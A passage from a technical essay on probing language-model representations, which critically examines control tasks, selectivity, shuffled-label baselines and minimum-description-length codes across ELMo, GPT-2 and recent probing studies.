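The formula also shows when a control task is useless. If no test word occurs in the training data, s = 0 and control accuracy can't exceed c on average, however well the probe memorises. Selectivity is then real accuracy minus roughly chance accuracy. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) trains linear probes to predict how often a letter occurs in a word. The word type determines that label, so memorisation would normally be a serious concern. The paper uses type-disjoint splits and omits control tasks because such splits already prevent memorisation.

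### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo, using 39,832 sentences, and measured accuracy on the development set. They compared linear probes (bilinear ones for edges, since an edge involves two words) with neural networks that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The first three columns of numbers are for unrestricted probes. The other two give selectivity with dropout and with the restriction Hewitt and Liang chose for each probe.

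| Target and probe | Real | Control | Selectivity | With dropout | With chosen restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 (rank 10) |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 (10 units) |
| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 (10 units) |
| Edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 (weight decay) |
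| Edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 (weight decay) |
| Edges, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 (50 units) |

(Some selectivities differ by 0.1 from the difference between the printed accuracies because of rounding.)

For part of speech, adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. The larger probe is far better at memorising, so we can learn little about ELMo from its small advantage on the real task. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right. A few very common words make up a large share of any text, so a probe that memorises only those words' tags will label many tokens correctly.

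The results for dependency edges are less clear. Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 3.3 points on the real task and 10.6 points on the control task. Memorisation could explain the improvement on the real task, but so could syntactic information that a bilinear probe can't use. Hewitt and Liang lean towards the second explanation for at least some of the improvement, and suggest that a researcher might reasonably choose the neural network here and then adjust it to be more selective.

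The most effective restriction for part of speech was narrowing the probe. A linear probe of rank 10 first reduces the activation to ten numbers and computes all 45 scores from those. This lowered real accuracy by 0.2 points and control accuracy by 7.2 points. Cutting the one-hidden-layer network from 1,000 units to 10 lowered them by 0.1 and 12.2 points. A few directions are enough to separate the real tags because words with the same tag have something in common, which isn't true of random tags.

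Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, also worked, especially for edges, but only within a narrow range of settings. Training on 10% or 1% of the sentences raised selectivity for part of speech and considerably lowered real accuracy for edges. Hewitt and Liang interpret the gain as a sign that real tags take fewer examples to learn than random ones. That is probably true, but the ceiling formula suggests another cause. A smaller training set contains fewer word types, so s falls and control accuracy has to fall too. If s dropped from 0.95 to 0.75, the ceiling would drop from 95.65% to 78.25% even if the probe could memorise just as well.

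Dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It slightly lowered the selectivity of both neural networks on part of speech. But it helped the linear probe and raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, compared with 7.9 for weight decay. The finding that dropout doesn't work therefore applies mainly to probes with hidden layers.

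### Comparing layers

Earlier studies had found that part-of-speech probes did better on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added a recurrent network with random weights, which received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The control accuracies in this table come from subtracting selectivity from real accuracy.

| Activations | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | Hidden layer: real | Hidden layer: selectivity |
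|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

A linear probe on the first layer is 0.6 points more accurate than one on the second, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer has higher accuracy because it is closer to the input, which makes the word easier to identify. The word's identity helps a probe predict its tag, so the first layer could score higher without representing parts of speech any better.

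Hewitt and Liang make a similar argument about the untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer predicted parts of speech with 97.1% accuracy from that network and 97.0% from ELMo's second layer. Words are harder to identify from the second layer, so they infer that a probe there must use something ELMo has learned, even though it is no more accurate.

I would put less weight on this than they do—

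a linear probe still got 65.2% of the random tags right on the second layer, so it could identify many of the words there. The 5.4-point gain in selectivity is a 6.0-point fall in control accuracy minus a 0.6-point fall in real accuracy. It is therefore direct evidence about how easily a probe can identify words, and only indirect evidence about parts of speech. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* is more cautious than the paper and concludes that the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer is better. The results for edges are also mixed. Going from the first layer to the second, selectivity rose from −1.0 to 1.4 for the probe with a hidden layer and fell from 6.7 to 6.2 for the bilinear one.

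### Learning the task and finding structure

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the activations encode linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. Their argument starts from the probe's cross-entropy, which splits into two parts. The first is H(T|R), the uncertainty about the label T that remains once the activation R is known. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a penalty for imperfect predictions. In the earlier coin example, the penalty is 0.53 bits for forecasting fifty-fifty when the coin lands heads nine times in ten.

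The KL divergence is never negative, so the cross-entropy of any probe is an upper limit on the uncertainty about the label that remains once the activations are known. The best probe gives the tightest limit, and restricting a probe to make it more selective can only loosen that limit. If the aim is to measure information, learning the task well is the same as finding the structure, and researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train.

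Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction by writing the same quantity another way:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

Suppose the labels have 3.6 bits of entropy. If the activations carry 3.4 bits of information about the labels and the probe's penalty is 0.3 bits, the cross-entropy is 0.5 bits. The cross-entropy is also 0.5 bits if the activations carry 3.2 bits and the penalty is 0.1 bits. We can't tell these cases apart from the loss alone, so the dichotomy makes sense even in information-theoretic terms.

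This reply is correct, but it doesn't fully justify the original question. By the theorem in the previous section, all activations that preserve the sentence contain equal information about the label, so any difference in loss between them must come from the KL term. A better defence is that Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether the network arranges words by part of speech or leaves the probe to learn the tags word by word. Two networks can differ in this respect even if their activations contain the same information about the label. This question concerns ease of extraction, which Pimentel and colleagues think still needs a more rigorous definition.

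Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity is nearly equivalent to the measure that Pimentel and colleagues prefer, which compares a probe on the activations with a probe on a version of them from which information has been deliberately removed. The proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. Labels fixed by word type are not independent of them, since no probe could otherwise have predicted 71% to 93% of the labels. The two measures also agreed little in the experiments, where their rank correlation over more than 10,000 probe settings was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this high because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single measure correlated about as weakly, but measures this weakly correlated would often favour different probes.

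### Ambiguity, lookup tables and memorisation

Pimentel and colleagues also object that control tasks lack the ambiguity that makes real tagging difficult, since a word like "love" has the same tag everywhere. The best reply is that this is deliberate, because a control task is supposed to measure how well a probe can memorise labels for word types, and context would interfere with that measurement. The objection does show that the two tasks differ in more than whether their labels are random. The control task can be easier if only the real task needs context, which is how selectivity can be negative. On the untrained network, the one-hidden-layer probe for edges had a selectivity of −9.0.

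A related objection is that a lookup table with no trained parameters can solve the control task. It returns the label that a word had in the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. Its error rate is the share of new words times the share of tokens without the most common tag, so its accuracy is

1 − (1 − s)(1 − c) = s + (1 − s)c

This is the ceiling derived above, so nothing can beat pure memorisation. Unlike the lookup table, which receives the word itself, a probe has to identify the word from a vector. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily the word can be identified from the vector, as well as on how many labels the probe can store.

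The last objection is that selectivity unfairly penalises memorisation. Pimentel and colleagues point out that memorising is a large part of knowing a language, since nobody can derive the meaning of a new word from general rules. One reply is that selectivity penalises what the probe memorises during its own training, while probing is meant to find out what the network learned during its training. Hewitt and Liang also recommend high accuracy together with high selectivity. Selectivity alone would be a poor guide, because it would favour a probe with 90% accuracy on the real task and 50% on the control task over one with 97% and 64%.

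The two groups also disagree about what a probe's mistakes reveal. Hewitt and Liang found that probes with a hidden layer often mislabelled words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, while linear probes made this mistake less often. They suspect that the larger probe detects plural endings and proper nouns separately and combines them itself. This would explain the errors, but they did not test it. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the larger probe is more accurate overall, so relying on it leads to fewer misinterpretations.

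### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Researchers sometimes assume that control accuracy depends only on the probe, because no network can have learned random labels. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption by running three methods on a trained GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights. Two of the methods were a linear probe and a neural network probe. The third trains no separate probe. It puts the tagging question into the model's input and trains a prefix of 200 artificial tokens that steers the frozen model towards the right answer.

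| Method | Trained: real | Trained: control | Trained: selectivity | Random: real | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Neural network probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. It was lower on the random model than on the trained one, by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the neural network probe and 67 for prompting. The two models also lead to opposite conclusions about prompting. It is the worst of the three methods by selectivity on the trained model, but on the random model it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that it learns very little by itself.

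This is strong evidence that selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. It is a weaker objection to Hewitt and Liang, whose comparison of layers already assumed that control accuracy varies with the activations. When the activations are fixed, differences in control accuracy still show which probe memorises more.

The two papers found effects in opposite directions, however. Control accuracy was higher on the untrained network than on ELMo, but lower on the random GPT-2 than on the trained one. This is probably because the untrained network in the ELMo study kept the trained word vectors as its input, whereas Li, Cotterell and Sachan reset everything. How easily a probe can recognise a word in an "untrained" network can therefore depend on which parts were reset.

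### What selectivity adds to a saturated score

A saturated part-of-speech probe may have learned a separate label for each word, or it may use a direction that many words share. High selectivity is evidence of a shared direction. It doesn't show that the network computes part of speech from context, because a real label that depends only on the word type can also have high selectivity.

Suppose a "network" is just a list of fixed word vectors, with no context. Its vocabulary has four equally common words, with the one-entry vectors −2, −1, 1 and 2. The first two words have the label − and the others +, so a linear probe with a threshold at 0 labels all of them correctly. If a fair coin flip sets each word's control label, a single threshold can fit eight of the 16 possible labellings perfectly and get three of the four words right in the rest. Control accuracy therefore averages 87.5%, and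 selectivity is 12.5 points. With a thousand words on the same line, control accuracy would be only slightly above 50%, and selectivity would approach 50 points.

The ELMo results include a real example of this. The untrained network had learned nothing about how to combine words, yet the linear probe on it had a selectivity of 20.6. Much of that presumably comes from the trained word vectors, which tend to be similar for words of the same category. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is fair if it means that the activations group words by that property, but the grouping may depend only on the individual words and not on their context.

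Low selectivity can be just as misleading. With the three linearly independent vectors of the previous section, a linear probe fits every possible labelling, so selectivity is zero whatever the real label is. A linear probe can memorise more words when the activations have more entries, so a wider model may have lower selectivity than a narrower one even if both represent parts of speech equally well.

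Selectivity also doesn't make a saturated score informative. Across the nine part-of-speech settings that Hewitt and Liang report for ELMo's first layer, real accuracy ranged only from 97.0% to 97.5%, while control accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 94.1%. Differences in selectivity between these probes are almost entirely differences in control accuracy, so ranking them by selectivity mostly ranks them by how badly they memorise.

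*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) subtracts the selectivity of a linear probe from that of a larger neural network probe and takes a negative result to mean that the larger probe picks up spurious correlations. For part of speech on ELMo's first layer, the result would be 4.5 − 26.0 = −21.5, although the larger probe was slightly better at the real task. The result is negative because the larger probe can memorise more random labels, which doesn't establish that it used spurious correlations on the real task.

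### Control tasks in recent studies

Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for MasakhaPOS, a part-of-speech dataset for African languages. They followed the original method, drawing a tag for each word from the distribution of real tags. They tested seven language models on six languages, using a neural network probe with 50 hidden units, chosen to balance simplicity and flexibility. The table gives selectivity at each model's best layer for four of the models and three of the languages.

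| Model | Igbo | Swahili | isiXhosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large, trained on 100 languages | 3.29 | 19.09 | 38.15 |
| AfroXLMR-large, adapted to 17 African languages | 7.62 | 21.82 | 42.49 |
| Nguni-XLMR-large, adapted to isiXhosa and three related languages | 3.60 | 19.09 | 43.13 |
| AfriBERTa, trained on 11 African languages | −0.82 | 18.79 | 30.87 |

Aduah and Meyer interpret selectivity as a measure of how well a model encodes a language's syntax. The comparisons within a language mostly support this interpretation. Adapting XLM-R to African languages raised selectivity in all three columns, and the model adapted specifically to isiXhosa and related languages had the highest selectivity on isiXhosa.

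Comparisons between languages are much harder to interpret. Aduah and Meyer attribute the low figures for Igbo to the scarcity of related languages in the models' training data. But AfriBERTa, which was trained on Igbo and not on isiXhosa, had a selectivity of −0.82 for Igbo and 30.87 for isiXhosa. It seems unlikely that its activations encode so much more about the syntax of a language that was absent from its training data.

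Differences in vocabulary could also explain the gap, because the control ceiling depends on s, the share of test words seen in training. isiXhosa builds long words out of many parts, so a large share of test words may never occur in training. Suppose s is 0.6 in one language and 0.95 in another, and the most common tag has a share of 0.25 in both. The control ceilings are then 70% and 96.25%. A probe with 90% real accuracy and perfect memory would have a selectivity of 20 in the first language and −6.25 in the second. These numbers are invented, and the real values of s would have to be checked, but they show that vocabulary alone can produce a gap of this size. Reporting s for each language, or computing selectivity only on words seen in training, would largely remove the problem.

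Aduah and Meyer used control tasks only for part of speech. For news topics and names of people and places, they compared the models with untrained networks instead. News topics belong to whole articles, so there is no word type to attach a random label to, and names often span several words.

Other studies have changed the unit that receives the random label. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 properties through the training of two language models and used selectivity to measure how linearly decodable each one was. Some of these properties are statistics of word pairs or triples, such as how likely a word is after the previous one, so they drew one control value for each pair or triple. The training and test sets had no pairs or triples in common, so, as with the letter counts, a probe could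 not do well on the control task by memorising, and selectivity there corrects for little. In another experiment, the probe read the activation just before a verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. A probe could do this by memorising which words tend to precede each form, so they attached the control label to the last token before the verb.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), success rates differ between positions, so a probe could predict success well just by identifying an activation's position. One of the study's control tasks therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label. A control task based on word types would have missed this shortcut, because it only measures how well a probe can memorise words.

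## What shuffled labels and other control labels can detect

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks give each word type one random label, so the labels a probe learns in training also apply in the test data. Some recent papers use the term "control task" when each example gets its own random label instead. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe shuffled labels this way in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, as do Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) for random answers to each question in *Cosine Misleads*. Both papers cite Hewitt and Liang, but random labels for each example can't measure what random labels for each word type do.

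### Why shuffled labels give a chance score

Suppose a dataset contains only the words "dog" and "run", each with 100 training tokens and 20 test tokens, and the activations identify the word perfectly. Half the labels are "noun" and half are "verb". For a control task, we draw one label per word type, for example "verb" for "dog" and "noun" for "run". A probe can learn these labels from the training tokens and get all 40 test tokens right.

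If we shuffle the labels across tokens instead, about half the "dog" tokens are labelled as nouns and half as verbs, in both the training and the test data, so whatever the probe predicts for "dog" is right about half the time. If the activations differ from token to token, the probe may be able to memorise every training label, but this doesn't help it predict the labels of new tokens.

More generally, suppose label k makes up a share pₖ of the test labels, and the probe predicts it for a share qₖ of the test examples. If the test labels are in random order, the expected accuracy is

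Σ pₖqₖ

When a probe is scored against test labels that have been shuffled at random, its expected accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common label. This limit holds for any activations and any size of probe. With two equally common labels, the expected accuracy is 50% whatever the probe predicts. The expected AUROC is 0.5 even when the labels are unbalanced.

The test labels have to be independent of the training labels, but they aren't quite independent if we shuffle all the labels in a small dataset and then split it. If we have ten examples, five with each label, and hold out one at a time, the training set always has four examples with the held-out label and five with the other. A probe that finds no pattern and predicts the majority label is therefore wrong every time. Keeping the label proportions the same in every fold avoids this.

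### Which errors shuffling reveals

A shuffled score well above chance means something is wrong with the experiment. If the researcher tests on the training data because of a coding error, a probe on wide activations may score near 100% on shuffled labels. Choosing the most predictive entries of the activation before splitting the data also raises the shuffled score, because some entries will match the labels by luck in both the training and test data. Reporting the best test score among many layers raises it too. To catch these mistakes, the researcher has to repeat the whole procedure, including the selection steps, with shuffled labels.

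Shuffling misses leaks that depend on related examples having the same label. For example, a probe may recognise a scientist who also appears in the training questions. Shuffling the labels question by question breaks the link between scientist and label, so the control score falls to chance while the real score stays inflated. A control task that assigns random labels by person instead of by word type would expose the leak, because all questions about a scientist would share the same label.

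Shuffling the labels also cannot show that the input determines the real label, because it removes every relation between inputs and labels. For Wilam's saturated probes on elements of Python, shuffled labels should give an accuracy of about 0.50 on both the trained and the untrained model.

### Varying the width of the probe

Bhardwaj and colleagues studied π0.5, a robot-control model that receives camera images, readings of the robot's own position and a written instruction. They trained probes to predict task progress, defined as the share of time remaining, which falls evenly from 1 to 0 over a successful attempt. The probes were a linear probe and neural networks with 32 to 1,024 hidden units, each trained on the real labels and on labels shuffled across all activations. Even the widest probes performed much better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues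 concluded that the decodability of progress is a meaningful property of the layer.

The procedure records errors on both training and held-out attempts, and the gap between the real probe's error and the shuffled-label probe's error means something different on each. On training data, a wide enough probe could fit the shuffled labels, so the gap would show how much the probe can memorise. On held-out attempts, no probe trained on shuffled labels can do better on average than a constant prediction. Always predicting 0.5 gives a mean absolute error of about 0.25, and a probe that overfits does worse. A large gap on held-out attempts therefore means only that the real probe beats a constant prediction, which its own error would already show.

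A more specific test found a shortcut that shuffling labels could not. Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, but kept the images and the robot's readings the same. The linear probe on the first layer of the language backbone had an R² of 0.95 on ordinary data, but its output hardly changed with the new instruction. They infer that the probe probably relies on vision alone. In a separate test with swapped fruit names, the robot still reached for the original fruit in all ten attempts. So although the probe was not tracking progress on the instructed task, it may have been accurately tracking what the robot was doing.

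They also trained a linear probe on the raw observations, to check whether progress was already linearly decodable from the input. On new attempts at one task, its mean absolute error was 11.97, compared with 0.103 for a probe on the model's activations. A constant guess has an error of about 0.25, so the raw-observation probe more likely failed because its fit to the 50 training attempts was unstable than because the images lacked the information. The comparison therefore can't show that the model made progress decodable.

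### A random answer for each question

Zhang, Fang and Liang trained five versions of a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. Before answering, the model generates a few internal vectors, called latents, which are trained to represent the relevant part of the image. Linear probes predicted the correct letter, A to D, with 48.7% to 69.1% accuracy from the activation that the model uses to produce its answer, and with 32.5% to 41.9% accuracy from the last latent.

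The paper's control assigned each of the 191 questions a random letter, with all four equally likely. Each question supplies one activation at each place, so no question appears in both a probe's training and test sets, and the expected control accuracy is 25%. The paper attributes any control accuracy above chance to the probe's capacity, but extra capacity can't raise the expected score on held-out questions.

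The real answers were also very uneven, with 71 As, 70 Bs, 27 Cs and 23 Ds, so always answering A would score 37.2%. On the latent, all five versions score above 25%, but four score below 37.2%. Shuffling the real letters would have preserved their frequencies. Always predicting A would then still score 37.2%, and a probe that predicts each letter in its true proportion would score 30.7% by the formula above. The result for the answer activation holds against the higher of these baselines, since its lowest accuracy is 11.5 points above 37.2%.

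A single random draw is also noisy with so few questions. The paper reports selectivity below 10 points on the latent for every version, including the one with 41.9% accuracy, so control accuracy for that version must have been above 31.9%, more than two standard errors above chance. Averaging over many draws would give a steadier comparison.

Random letters don't show whether the probe relies on the type of question. Probes on the average activation over the question's tokens scored 43.9% to 62.2%. For one version, this was only 2.7 points below the score from the answer activation. The question's activations may include information from the image too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the wording. It does show how much of the score could come from something other than the final step of answering.

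### Position in a chain of reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses controls built around a shortcut based on token position. The study had two language models solve problems step by step and stored the activation at every token they wrote. It then copied each activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately, and labeled the activation by whether that answer was correct. Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could use position to help predict the labels.

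The origin control, described in the previous section, assigns one random label to each position. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, separately in each fold. This keeps each position's real success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes there. The table gives the mean AUROC over 25 tasks.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
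|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The within-position control measures the shortcut better because it keeps the real relation between position and success. Suppose there are only two positions, with equally many activations and success rates of 30% and 10%. Ranking activations by position alone gives an AUROC of about 0.66, both on the real labels and after shuffling within positions. In the origin control, position determines the label completely, so the same ranking method can reach 1 if the two positions have different labels. But the origin control's labels vary randomly from one position to the next, which makes them harder for a linear probe to fit than a success rate that declines gradually. Its score therefore reflects how precisely a probe can read the position, and could be higher or lower than what position contributes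 to the real score.

The real probe scored higher than the within-position control for all 50 combinations of model and task, though by only 0.042 for Qwen on questions about causal judgement. Position alone therefore explains little of the average score. The probes could still be detecting easy questions, whose activations succeed at many positions. The shuffle breaks the link between a question and its success rate, so a probe that detects only easy questions could also score higher than the control.

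A different shuffle could preserve both each question's success rate and the success rate at each position. Suppose one question has a success at position 5 but not at position 9, and another has the reverse. Swapping the two questions' labels at these positions leaves the number of successes unchanged for both questions and both positions. Many such swaps within a fold would randomise the labels while keeping what position and question difficulty each predict separately. The real probe would have to beat this control to show that it detects something about the particular step of reasoning.

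### Predicting the shortcut with a second probe

A researcher can train a separate probe to predict the suspected shortcut, instead of randomising the labels. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, did this for word sequences that follow abstract patterns, such as ABBA in "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". Each input contained two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of another. One linear probe predicted which of six patterns the input followed, and another predicted the last visible word.

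They trained the pattern probe on one vocabulary and tested it on another with no words in common, then swapped the two. The pattern probe did best in the middle layers, where the word probe did worse. They interpret this as a shift from information about particular words to information about rules.

The pattern probe can't rely on memorised words because it was trained and tested on different vocabularies. The word probe measures how easily the last word can be predicted at each layer. It is not a matched control, because it was trained and tested within one vocabulary and its labels differed from the pattern probe's. Each of its inputs was also reduced to at most 200 numbers, although with 120 sequences per vocabulary this probably discarded little. The difference between the two probes' accuracies at a given layer is therefore hard to interpret, but the trend in each probe's accuracy across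 layers is more useful.

Both probes also used only what a layer adds to the activation. A layer can leave a word's identity in the activation without adding it again, so poor accuracy for words doesn't show that the full activation no longer contains that information.

The separate vocabularies do not prevent another shortcut. The six patterns are AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB, so the three visible words of the last example narrow the choice to two. A probe that detected only the repetitions in those three words could reach 50% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing, without using the complete examples. Accuracy above 50% requires information about how the earlier examples ended.

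### When no word type is shared

Random labels are useful only if they recur in the test data, as the ceiling formula for control tasks showed. The study of reasoning chains dropped the origin control when it tested probes on tasks other than the ones they were trained on, because a position's random label in one task is unrelated to its label in another.

Datta and colleagues left control tasks out of their study of letter counts because no word occurs in both their training and test data. They are right that this prevents a probe from memorising whole words.

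A control could still be useful. The probes read the activation at a word's last token, and in the main experiment the training and test sets share word fragments, though no whole words. If a model splits both "kindness" and "happiness" before "ness", the probe can learn that words with this ending usually have at least two s's. Closely related words, such as "distribute" and "distribution", can also be divided between the training and test sets. Length is another clue, since words with three e's tend to be longer than words with none.

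In a separate experiment on individual fragments, Datta and colleagues used training and test sets with no fragments in common, and accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B exceeded 90% in the early layers. Memorised fragments can't explain that score, although length and familiar letter sequences might contribute to it. Accuracy was above 80% at the last token of whole words, which they take as evidence that the model combines the counts of a word's fragments. The main alternative explanation is that the probe relies on the last fragment alone, and it could do so even if the training and test sets share no words.

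### Designing a control

To design a control, a researcher identifies a shortcut the probe might use, then creates labels that only that shortcut can predict. If the shortcut is the word's last fragment, the researcher could shuffle the real letter counts among words with the same ending, separately within the training and test sets. Each ending would keep its usual range of counts, but the rest of the word would no longer predict the label. If the real probe did no better than this control, its score would not be evidence that the model combines fragments. Shuffling among words of the same length would test length in the same way.

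The groups have to be large enough for the shuffle to change labels. If only one word in a set has a particular ending, shuffling leaves its label unchanged, and a control made mostly of such words would be nearly identical to the real task. The groups also have to appear in both the training and test sets, or the probe can't apply what it has learned about them. Reporting the share of labels that changed and the share of test examples whose group occurs in training would let readers check both conditions.

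## Measuring how easily a label can be extracted

If two layers both keep the inputs distinct, they contain the same information about any label that the input determines. They can then differ only in how hard that label is to extract, which final accuracy measures poorly. Two probes may both reach 97%, but one may need a few thousand training examples and the other several hundred thousand, or one may need a few dozen hidden units and the other several hundred. Several measures take into account the amount of data or the size of the probe as well as the accuracy reached.

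### Sending the labels in as few bits as possible

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort of extracting a label as the length of a message. A sender has a list of activations and their labels, and must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. With K possible labels and no other information, each label takes log₂ K bits. If both had the same trained probe, a label to which the probe assigned probability p would take only −log₂ p bits, so the whole message would be as long as the probe's total cross-entropy.

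But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the message must also convey, directly or indirectly, what the probe learned from the labels. Unlike cross-entropy, description length includes the bits needed for this.

The online code pays indirectly. The two people agree beforehand on the type of probe, the random seed and the training procedure, and divide the data into blocks. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels at log₂ K bits each. Both people train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its probabilities to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in this way to the end. The codelength is

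L = t₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ log₂ p(yⱼ | hⱼ)

The sum covers every label after the first block, and p is the probe trained on the blocks before the one that contains yⱼ. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, up to 50% and 100%. The probe predicts each label before training on it, so memorising labels shortens the message only if it helps predict later ones.

### Two probes with the same accuracy

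Suppose a text contains four nouns and four verbs, and each word occurs eight times. Sending the 64 labels without a probe takes 64 bits. Network A has one activation for all nouns and another for all verbs. Network B has a different activation for each word.

A very simple probe can count how often each label occurs with each activation. If an activation has already occurred m times, k of them with the label "noun", the probe gives "noun" a probability of (k + 1)/(m + 2), and it updates its counts after every label. The label at an activation's first occurrence has a probability of 1/2, so it takes one bit to encode. If the label is always the same, its probability then rises to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. The product over m occurrences is 1/(m + 1), so encoding all m labels takes log₂(m + 1) bits.

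Network A has two activations with 32 occurrences each, so sending the labels takes 2 log₂ 33, or about 10.1 bits. Network B has eight activations with eight occurrences each, so sending them takes 8 log₂ 9, or about 25.4 bits. Both probes end up labelling every word correctly, but network B's message is two and a half times as long because its probe had to learn each word separately. On network B, random labels for the eight words would take exactly as many bits as the real ones.

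The sender could instead transmit the rule first, by sending one label for each distinct activation. This takes 2 bits for network A and 8 for network B, and the receiver can use the rule to fill in all 64 labels.

The variational code extends this idea to probes with real-valued weights, where the sender must also decide how precisely to specify each weight. It gives the weights a probability distribution β and compares it with a prior distribution α that both people know:

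L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the weights. If the exact value of a weight hardly affects the predictions, its distribution can stay close to the prior, and encoding it takes almost no bits. The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights are drawn from β. Training minimises the sum. Voita and Titov chose a prior that also removes unnecessary units, which let them see how large a probe each task needed.

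### Real and random tags on ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The training set contained about 950,000 labels, which would take about 5,200 kilobits to send without a probe. The codelengths in the table are in kilobits.

| Activations | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Online code: real | Online code: control | Variational code: real | Variational code: control |
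|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| ELMo, second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

On the word vectors, which contain no context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the real tags had the shorter code. Accuracy and codelength seem to measure different things here, although Voita and Titov conclude that codelength is correct and accuracy is not. Ambiguous words limit the probe's final accuracy on the real tags. But similar words tend to share real tags, so the probe learns most of those tags from fewer examples.

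The pruned probes also differed in size. On the first layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, and the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

Both codes are shorter on ELMo's first layer than on its second, so the first layer is better for part of speech by description length, as it is by accuracy, whereas the second is better by selectivity. But the code for random tags is also shorter on the first layer, which means that words are easier to identify there, and that could shorten the code for real tags too. Subtracting the code length for real tags from that for random tags gives 419 kilobits on the first layer and 602 on the second, which ranks the layers in the same order as selectivity does.

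The main advantage of code length over accuracy is stability. Voita and Titov tried ten probes, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real tags with eight of the ten probes, but the real tags had the shorter code with all ten. The online codes for real tags ranged from 163 to 173 kilobits on the word vectors, 87 to 96 on the first layer and 107 to 116 on the second, so the order of the three was the same for every probe. With accuracy, the order of the first and second layers depended on the random seed. One seed gave 97.48% for the first layer and 97.31% for the second, and another gave 97.38% and 97.48%.

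The gap between real and random tags varied much more. On the second layer, the code for random tags ranged from 696 to 1,016 kilobits. None of the ten probes was linear, so the experiment doesn't show how much a linear probe's codelength would vary. The two codes are also not guaranteed to agree this closely. Voita and Titov point out that Blier and Ollivier found in 2018 that variational codes for image classifiers were far longer than online ones.

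### Codelengths in recent studies

Recent studies mostly use the online code, which needs only an ordinary probe and repeated training. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it to measure information about gender. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it for features of speech sounds, and divides the uniform codelength by the online codelength so that results from datasets of different sizes can be compared.

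This compression score still depends on dataset size, because a larger dataset spreads the code length needed for learning over more labels. For network A in the example, the score is 64/10.1, or about 6.3. With ten times as much text from the same eight words, it would be about 38, even though the network is the same. Comparing languages fairly would require the same number of examples for each.

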